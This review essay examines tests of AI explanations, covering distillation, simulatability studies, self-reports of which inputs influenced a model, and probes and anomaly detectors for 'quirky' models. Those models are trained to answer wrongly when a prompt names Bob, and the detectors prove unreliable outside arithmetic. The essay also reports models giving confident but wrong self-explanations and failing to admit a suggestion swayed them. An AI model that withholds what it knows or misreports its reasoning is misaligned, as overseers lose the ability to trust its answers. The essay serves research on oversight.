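In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher network. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) argued in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* that the teacher's explanations may not carry over to the student, and showed images for which the two networks had clearly different SHAP maps. Their remedy, XDistillation, first trains a separate network to predict the teacher's SHAP map from the image. The student then receives the predicted map as an extra source of features.

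The XDistillation study compared the students' explanations directly with the teacher's, which is the right comparison, but the results hardly support the claim that ordinary distillation fails. On CIFAR-10, the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's SHAP maps was 0.027 with ordinary distillation and 0.026 with XDistillation. A score for how well their most important patches matched rose from 68.3% to 70.5%, with larger gains for Grad-CAM (56.1% to 62%) and LIME (50.1% to 54.4%). The XDistillation student had 27% more parameters, so some of the improvement could come from its size. The comparison also lacks a student trained without a teacher, which would have shown how much similarity to expect from learning the same task.

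Alharbi and colleagues also showed 30 people heat maps from the teacher and both students, and asked which two networks were most alike. Eighteen chose the teacher and the XDistillation student, compared with about ten expected from guessing.

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, took a more direct approach, which they call e²KD. They added the similarity of the explanations to the training objective:

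$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{KD}+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(E_T(x),E_S(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ measures the difference between the two networks' probabilities, $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's explanations for the class that the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to matching the explanations. The table compares ordinary distillation with e²KD on ImageNet, using Grad-CAM maps. Agreement is the share of test images that the student and teacher give the same label.

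| Training images per class | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, e²KD | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, e²KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 63.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

When images are scarce, the student can learn things from the teacher's explanations that it would otherwise need more examples to learn. With the full dataset, the explanations add almost nothing, and a student trained to match both the teacher's explanations and its probabilities still labelled 18% of the images differently from the teacher.

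A second experiment tests more directly whether similar explanations lead to similar behaviour on new inputs. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land. The teacher had been specially trained to rely on the bird and ignore the background. Its predictions on these photographs give a student little indication of which of the two it uses, but its heat maps show this. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested students of four designs on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. Ordinary students were right 20.5% to 27.5% of the time and agreed with the teacher on 55.5% to 59% of the photographs. With e²KD, accuracy rose to between 32.2% and 37.8% and agreement to between 64.4% and 68.7%.

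So making explanations more alike on one set of images made behaviour more alike on another, where the predictions alone had been ambiguous. This is the best evidence so far for inferring behaviour from explanations, though the effect was partial. There were only two classes, so the students' accuracy of below 50% means that they still followed the background more often than the bird. The published figures imply that even the teacher was right on at most 65% of the swapped photographs.

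This evidence also concerns training rather than auditing. An auditor who finds similar maps in two finished models doesn't know what produced the similarity. Heo, Joo and Moon's manipulated classifiers, for instance, show that training can also change a network's maps while barely affecting its accuracy.

### Maps scored against human outlines

Some studies of distillation compare the student's maps with regions that people have marked, instead of with the teacher's maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could still detect the teacher's influence this way because they used two teachers, one of which had been trained to concentrate its attributions inside boxes drawn around the objects. The share of attribution inside the boxes was 75.7% for this teacher and 65.0% for the other. Their ordinary students had similar scores, 60.1% and 58.9%, but their e²KD students scored 71.1% and 60.3%, which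 suggests that e²KD passed on the first teacher's focus.

Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, tested distillation on 12 pairings of three teachers with four students, including pairs with very different designs. They scored each map by how well it fell within human-drawn outlines of objects. Distillation improved the coarse Grad-CAM maps of most students but worsened the finer Guided Grad-CAM maps of some. In a separate test with one pair, giving the teacher's probabilities 90% of the weight in training lowered accuracy and every map score. A weight of 10% raised accuracy by 1% over the student's starting point and slightly improved the coarse maps. Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation transfers the image regions a model uses more readily than the fine detail.

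Their scores can't establish this, because a student's map can move closer to the human outline while becoming less like the teacher's. If the teacher relies partly on the background, a faithful student should too, and it would score lower as a result. ResNet-34, the smallest residual network, scored nearly the same with every teacher. Czufarow and Babin take this to mean that the student's design limits what it can inherit, but it could equally mean that the student inherited little from any of them.

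There are other reasons for caution. The paper describes the result for at least one of the 12 pairs as "anticipated". In the one-pair test, only 7.7% to 9.7% of the Grad-CAM attribution fell inside the outlines. A map spread evenly over the picture would score the same percentage as the object's share of the picture, so these maps locate the objects poorly unless the objects are small. The finer maps also depend on Guided Backpropagation, whose output barely changed when the model's weights were randomised in the 2018 sanity checks.

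### Maps that give away the answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues used student models to judge attribution methods. They reasoned that if a method captures how a translation model connects its input to its output, its maps should help another model translate. Each map has a row for every word or word fragment in the source sentence and a column for every one in the translation. They trained new students on 220,000 sentence pairs and combined the teacher's maps with the students' attention scores. The students received maps during both training and testing.

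The table gives French-to-English results for multiplying the two, which was the most successful way of combining them. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100. Value Zeroing blanks out a word's contribution inside the attention mechanism and measures how much the representations of other words change.

| Source of the maps | BLEU, Marian-MT teacher | BLEU, mBART teacher |
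|---|---|---|
| No maps | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.1 | 37.5 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 59.7 |
| Value Zeroing | 54.1 | 63.0 |

An improvement from 27 to 63 is suspiciously large and probably comes from a leak. Computing a map requires giving the teacher a finished translation, and this test used the same human translation that the student had to reproduce. The number of columns in the map can reveal the translation's length. Each column also shows which source words matter for a given word of the translation, which reveals much of the word order.

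Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this leak, call the setup an oracle setting, and use the scores only to rank the methods. But the leak can distort the ranking too, because a map with more information about the translation will help the student more, whether or not it is faithful to the teacher. A method that encoded the translation in the map would rank first but explain nothing, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

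The ranking also depends on how the student uses the maps. In German-to-English translation with the mBART teacher, attention maps raised BLEU by 12.9 points when the researchers multiplied them with the student's scores, but lowered it by one or two points with each of the other three ways of combining them.

The large gains came from adding the maps to the encoder, the part of the student that reads the source sentence and normally has no access to the translation. Adding them to cross-attention, where the student connects the translation to the source, usually hurt performance. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's wording drifts from the reference, so the maps' columns no longer line up with the words it is producing. If so, the maps were acting as instructions for producing one particular translation.

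In another version of the test, the maps came from the teacher's own translation, which the student had to reproduce. This version compares the student with the teacher, but each map still depends on the text the student has to predict. Giving students the maps only during training, as e²KD does, would remove this leak.

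## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict what a model will do

Anyone who uses an explanation as a proxy for a model's behaviour relies on it to predict that behaviour. Researchers can test whether the explanation helps by asking an observer to predict the model's outputs with and without it. The observer can be a person or a language model. Researchers call this a simulation test because the observer tries to simulate the model.

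In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed input. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how much it improves that second kind of prediction.

### One employee, two records

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, read a description of an employee and predicted that the person would soon leave the company. Its explanation stressed the employee's short time there. A changed version of the description gave the employee more education and more time at the company.

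A forward test would ask the observer to predict GPT-5.2's answer to the first record. The observer would have to learn from explanations of other records, because the explanation of this one, a sentence about why the employee will leave, would reveal the answer.

In the counterfactual test, the observer gets both records and GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and predicts its answer to the second. The records differ in education and length of service, and the observer doesn't know which affects GPT-5.2's answer more. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. The explanation gives short service as the main reason for the first answer, and service is longer in the second record, so the observer would naturally expect GPT-5.2's second answer to be that the employee will stay.

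GPT-5.2 did predict that, and all five language models acting as observers correctly predicted its answer when they had its explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given the same answer as GPT-5.2 to the first record, but its explanation stressed low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the observers had that explanation instead of GPT-5.2's, all five were wrong.

Researchers repeat this over thousands of pairs and subtract the accuracy without explanations from the accuracy with them. The subtraction is essential because an observer can score well without understanding the model. If a model keeps its answer on 75% of the changed inputs, an observer who always predicts "no change" is right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 80% with explanations would then be only five percentage points better. Mayne and colleagues point out that an influential earlier version of the test, by Chen and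 colleagues, measured only the accuracy with explanations.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an early test of whether LIME and four other kinds of explanation helped people predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews and income records. They balanced the models' correct and incorrect outputs so that participants couldn't do well just by working out the right answer themselves. The only clear benefits came from LIME on the income records and from explanations based on similar examples in the counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

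### Attributions in words against written reasons

Language models can also write their own explanations, and Hong and Roth (2026) compared these with attributions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each answer, the researchers computed Shapley-based attributions for the sentences of the passage and then for the words of the top sentence. They put the results into a template, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence, followed by that sentence.

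The models also wrote their own reasons, either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. GPT-5 mini, the observer, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain in percentage points, counting a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation shown to the observer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
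|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reasons written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Attributed sentences therefore helped prediction more than reasons written after the answer, but not more than reasoning written before it. Single words did not help. A randomly chosen sentence gave a gain of only 4.5 points for Llama, so the attribution method was selecting informative sentences.

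It may have picked out information about the passage rather than about the model. The prompts printed in the study give the observer both questions and the first answer, but not the passage, even though the formal description of the test includes it. In one published example, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the model declined to answer. Without an explanation, the observer guessed that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning noted that the passage didn't mention the Eastern office, which anyone who had read the passage could have seen, and the observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline.

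The observer kept between 79% and 98% of the gain when it predicted one model's answers using another model's reasoning, which supports this reading. Hong and Roth accept that the gain came mainly from information about the task. They think the rest reflects something specific to each model. This is plausible, but a cleaner test would give the observer the passage in both conditions.

The advantage of attributed sentences also depended on the observer. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer instead of GPT-5 mini, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while step-by-step reasoning still gave a gain of 17.9. GPT-5 mini gained about half as much from the top sentence and word together as from the sentence alone, even though the longer explanation contains everything in the shorter one. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such difference. At least part of the ranking must therefore come from how a particular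 observer responds to the wording.

Hong and Roth also trained a small student model on the answers of each of the three models, with and without their explanations. Adding attributed sentences changed the student's accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while adding step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. In this study, the only one here that tests attributions directly, they helped somewhat when the observer could read them but not as training material.

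### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations from 18 language models released in 2025. They used seven datasets, including medical records, income records and moral dilemmas, and took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each. The second input in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in one or two features, except for the moral dilemmas, which needed a separate procedure. The observer had the full text of both inputs, so the explanation didn't have to supply missing facts.

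A gain of 5 points is harder to achieve from 90% than from 60%, so they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

This is the Normalized Simulatability Gain. It is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help and negative if they do harm. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the score is 9.55/27.5, or 34.7%. The results for nine of the models, averaged over five observers, were:

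| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

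All 18 models had positive scores. Within the Qwen family, scores rose steadily with size, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest overall, so more capable models don't reliably explain themselves better.

The score is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many correct predictions the explanations spoiled, which would matter to an auditor. Suppose an observer makes 29 mistakes in 100 predictions without explanations. If explanations correct 10 of those mistakes and spoil no correct predictions, the score is 34%. It is also 34% if they correct 14 and spoil 4.

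The average score also differed widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes records but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so an observer who believed the explanation would have made the wrong prediction.

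Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers are wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. The label is a bit harsh, because the definition doesn't require that any of the observers would have been right without the explanation. In the income data, these failures were more common when education changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This is some evidence that the models' explanations weren't concealing social bias, at least on this task.

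Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Predictions based on the models' explanations scored far lower for both.

### Explanations from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict what a model will do, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

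| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have access to facts about themselves that an outsider lacks.

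I would emphasize that another model's explanation gave the observers 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped them didn't depend on information that only the model had. Without explanations, the observers predicted a change of answer when there was none between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. A crude hint that small changes rarely alter the answer might have achieved part of this reduction, but the study didn't test one.

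The remaining advantage is real but doesn't require introspection. A model that gives great weight to length of service may also tend to write about it, whether or not the model can observe its own computation. The outside model was also at a disadvantage, because it was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the other model's, and had seen none of that model's answers. It might have done as well if it had seen thousands of them.

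### People and stronger observers

The observers in these experiments were language models. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes/no question that needed some general knowledge, GPT-4's answer to it, and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up with and without GPT-4's explanation.

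The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 independent answers in each condition, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. But their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is a problem for using explanations to help people supervise models, because the participants became much surer of predictions that had hardly improved. One participant read that GPT-4 compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, inferred that it would judge police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

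Two language models acting as observers appeared to gain far more, with accuracy rising by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. But these models could decline to guess, and the scoring seems to count a refusal as a mistake, since the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one kind of yes/no question before it saw any explanation. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models guessing more often rather than more accurately. The models also agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so they were poor substitutes for people in this test.

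The smaller gain for the stronger observer has a parallel in Mayne and colleagues' data:

| Observer | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The last column gives each observer's NSG, calculated from their accuracies. The stronger observers gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, even though normalizing is meant to correct for a high starting point. Presumably they had already worked out much of what the explanations contained. Normalized scores from studies with different observers are therefore not comparable.

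### Behaviour that nobody expected

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, which are messier than medical records and yes/no questions. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which shows that the original names had caused most of the errors.

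A language model used as an investigator found thousands of such cases and edited the prompts to test possible causes. An observer then read the original conversation and a description of one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that the correct answers were clear.

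The observer first received tools that read Gemma's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about this activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. The table gives the probability that the observer rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Observer | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
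|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. This result is more convincing because some of the researchers had helped create two of the tools and had no reason to want them to fail. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the strange behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly named the edited feature as the cause in 0.6% of the cases where that feature did cause the behaviour. These results don't settle whether such tools can uncover information that never reaches the model's output.

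Explanations written by the models themselves did no better. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour and gave the replies to five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The replies didn't help any of the observers predict what the models would do. The researchers then trained the two models on the investigators' reports, which list causes along with the edits that revealed them. After this training, the models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate.

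If following an explanation leads to the right prediction 70% of the time, doing so helps an observer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time but hurts one who would be right 80% of the time. The trained models wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, and strong observers apparently gave them too much weight.

Step-by-step reasoning can mislead in the same way. Researchers asked a smaller Qwen model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and the explanation in its reasoning was that the show is popular. Someone who accepted this explanation would predict that the order of the list doesn't matter, but when the researchers moved the show from first place to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

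Karvonen and colleagues also tested for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, using the same number of examples. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The outsider in this test had learned from almost 24,000 examples of the target's behaviour, whereas Mayne and colleagues' outsider had seen none. The two results are compatible if a model's advantage in explaining itself comes mostly from familiarity with its own behaviour, which an outsider can gain from examples.

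### Reports of which information mattered

A user who suggests an answer and then gets the same answer from a model may want to know whether the model would have given it anyway. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they relied on, or "none". This line is a short attribution in words, and it implies a prediction about how the model would answer without that information.

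They checked this by removing the information and running the model four more times. If the model had given the suggested answer, and gave it again in at most one of the four runs, the suggestion counted as influential. If the answer came back in at least three runs, or the model hadn't followed the suggestion in the first place, it didn't. The score averages the accuracy on the two kinds of case:

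$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{named}\mid\text{influential})+P(\text{not named}\mid\text{not influential})\big]$$

A model scores 0.5 if it always names the suggestion or never names it. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 named only 10% of the suggestions that had influenced it. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of those that hadn't influenced it.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, correcting only the final line of each answer to match the result of the removal test. Scores rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and to between 0.85 and 0.90 for the other three. Training Qwen3-8B on the same lines in shuffled order left its score at 0.50, so learning the format alone does not explain its improvement.

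These totals somewhat overstate how well the method works. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would score 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong answer that a user has suggested unless the suggestion influenced them. The cases where the answer did match are better evidence, because the rule can score only 0.5 on them. In these cases, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82.

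The skill of reporting influences carried over only partly to other kinds of information. When Qwen3-8B was trained on user suggestions alone, it got worse at reporting the influence of search results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this and helped with some new kinds, but the score for notes in the system prompt, where developers put instructions, stayed at about 0.63. Another model, trained to admit in its reasoning that a suggestion had influenced it, scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the final answer, which the user reads.

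### Why the results differ

Qwen3-8B's explanations had a normalized gain of 29.2% in Mayne and colleagues' study but none in Karvonen and colleagues' later one. Observer strength can't explain the difference, because weak observers gained the most in the earlier study, while even weak observers gained nothing from the untrained explanations in the later one. The later study turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have made its explanations worse. But Gemma models, which don't reason that way, did well in the earlier study, so the tasks are probably the main reason the results differ.

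Each patient record in the heart disease data has nine features. If two of them change and an explanation names three at random, it will include at least one of the changed features 58% of the time. A model that names the features doctors consider important will often describe its own behaviour correctly too, because it learned from the same medical writing they did. A long conversation contains far more things that could change. Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviour to study because it was unexpected, and a plausible explanation is least likely to be correct when the true cause is odd, such as the name of a parameter.

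The choice of changed inputs affects the results even within one task. In Hong and Roth's study with people, unaided accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers altered the question. When a follow-up only changed "all" to "some", most participants repeated the first answer and were usually right, which left little room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain for one model shrank as the changed records differed more from the original. Half of Karvonen and colleagues' edits had no real effect, but the investigator had thought them worth testing, so an observer couldn't easily dismiss them.

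Studies also differ in what the unaided observer lacks. In the comparison of attributions with written reasons, the observer apparently lacked the passage, so almost any explanation that quoted or described it could help. In the employee example, the observer had all the facts and lacked only the weight GPT-5.2 gave to each. A large gain is much weaker evidence that an explanation describes the model in the first case than in the second.

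### What a correct prediction proves

Mayne and colleagues go too far in treating their score as a measure of faithfulness, with 1 meaning perfectly faithful. An explanation that only listed the model's answers to all the changed inputs would score 1 without describing how the model reached them. Their swapped explanations are a more realistic example. Claude's account of an answer can help an observer predict GPT-5.2, but it doesn't describe GPT-5.2's computation.

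An accurate explanation can also score poorly on these tests, so a low score doesn't show that an explanation is false. A complete and accurate list of a network's weights would be useless to a person trying to predict its answers, and an explanation that correctly identified the cause of one answer could fail on a follow-up question that depended on something else.

For some purposes, an explanation that reliably predicts the forest's decisions is good enough, even if it doesn't describe how the forest makes them. The refused loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a shorter loan would be approved. The explanation still needs to be tested on the kind of change the applicant might make, because in these studies success with one kind of change did not carry over to another.

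An explanation can correctly predict what a model will do and still misdescribe its reasoning. Suppose a user suggests an answer that the model would have given anyway, and the model reports that it did not rely on the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues' test counts this report as correct because removing the suggestion leaves the answer unchanged. But they acknowledge that the suggestion may still have reinforced the answer inside the model.

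## Tests of whether explanations reveal what a model knows but does not say

A language model can work out the right answer to a question and still give a wrong one, for example because its training rewarded it for agreeing with users. A supervisor who suspected this would want to recover the right answer from inside the model. Input attributions are badly suited for this because they explain a single number, usually the score of the answer the model gave. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the standard gradient methods all explain a single number. The attributions don't reflect any information in the model that doesn't affect that number.

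### A right answer in an inner layer

Suppose a small network answers the question of whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. It has three inputs: $n$ is 1 for cities north of the equator, $e$ is 1 for cities east of Greenwich, and $a$ is 1 if the question names Alice and 0 if it names Bob. An inner layer holds both $n$ and $e$, and the network then outputs

$$f=a\,n+(1-a)\,e$$

New York has $n=1$ and $e=0$, so the network correctly answers yes when the question names Alice but wrongly answers no when it names Bob. In Bob's case, the gradient for $n$ is $a$, which is zero. Integrated Gradients also gives $n$ a score of zero if the baseline names Bob. The inner layer contains the right answer, but the scores don't show it.

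The result changes with a different baseline. If half of the baseline questions name Alice, and $n$ and $e$ each independently have a 50% chance of being 1, SHAP gives $n$ a score of 0.125 for the question about New York. This score reflects how the network would answer Alice and does not show whether it worked out the hidden answer while answering Bob. A second network could check the name first, never work out $n$ for Bob, and still give the same outputs for every input. By implementation invariance, it would also get a score of 0.125.

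Attributions would be even less informative for a language model, which reads the city's name instead of its coordinates. The name matters whether the model goes on to use latitude or longitude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same limitation for images, where saliency maps can highlight influential pixels but don't show how a network represents those pixels and uses them across its layers.

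A researcher could instead compute attributions for the inner unit that holds $n$. This would work, but the hard part, finding that unit, would have to come first.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test whether this hidden information can be found. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with correct answers and a plausible but faulty rule for answering. The hemisphere example above is based on one of these sets. In another, the faulty rule is to call a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. They fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models trained to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow the faulty rule when it named Bob.

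To look for the right answers, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input). A linear probe computes

$$s(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $s(x)$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts naming Alice and tested them on prompts naming Bob.

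Such a probe could learn to detect the truth or to predict what the model is about to say, since these are the same for Alice. Only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree can distinguish the two. In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the truth, but in later layers they sometimes tracked Bob's wrong answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. This rule doesn't use Bob's questions, so a supervisor could apply it without knowing when the model was wrong.

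They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance the probe recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, which compared the activations after each of the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the two.

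In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scored on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the situation of a supervisor who can check only easy answers. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. Recovery was 92% for hemispheres and for the sentiment of reviews, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

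These are good results for such simple classifiers, but the setting is favourable. The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, and most of the fine-tuning changed them only slightly, by adding small sets of weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. The probes also needed correct labels for the easy questions. Two methods that find a direction in the activations without such labels recovered 54% on average when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when fitted to all the questions, the situation in which a supervisor would most want to use them.

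### Comparing an input with trusted cases

A less ambitious approach is to check whether a model is working in its usual way. The researcher records internal features on trusted inputs, where the model behaves normally, and flags any new input whose features look different. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(v(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v(x)-\mu)}$$

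Here $v(x)$ is the list of features for the new input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of those features on the trusted inputs. A difference between $v(x)$ and $\mu$ counts for more in directions where the trusted inputs vary little.

Mallen and colleagues used the probes' outputs at every layer as features and Alice's easy questions as the trusted inputs. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by flagging any prompt without that name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) corrected this by using 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, with different names for training and testing the detectors. On every set of questions except modular addition, their detector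 did no better than before, and on some it did worse.

The tests covered many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors used activations directly, and others used sparse autoencoder features or the effect of rephrasing the question. Besides Mahalanobis distance, the scoring rules included the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. The table gives the average and best AUROC for each set of questions.

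| Questions | Average, Mistral 7B | Average, Llama 3.1 8B | Best, Mistral 7B | Best, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
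| Contradiction or implication | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but unreliably for everything else, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Llama's low scores on the hemisphere and science questions are not evidence against the detectors, because Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names and so had no unusual behaviour to detect. It did learn to do so for sentiment and population, but the average detector still performed close to chance on those tasks.

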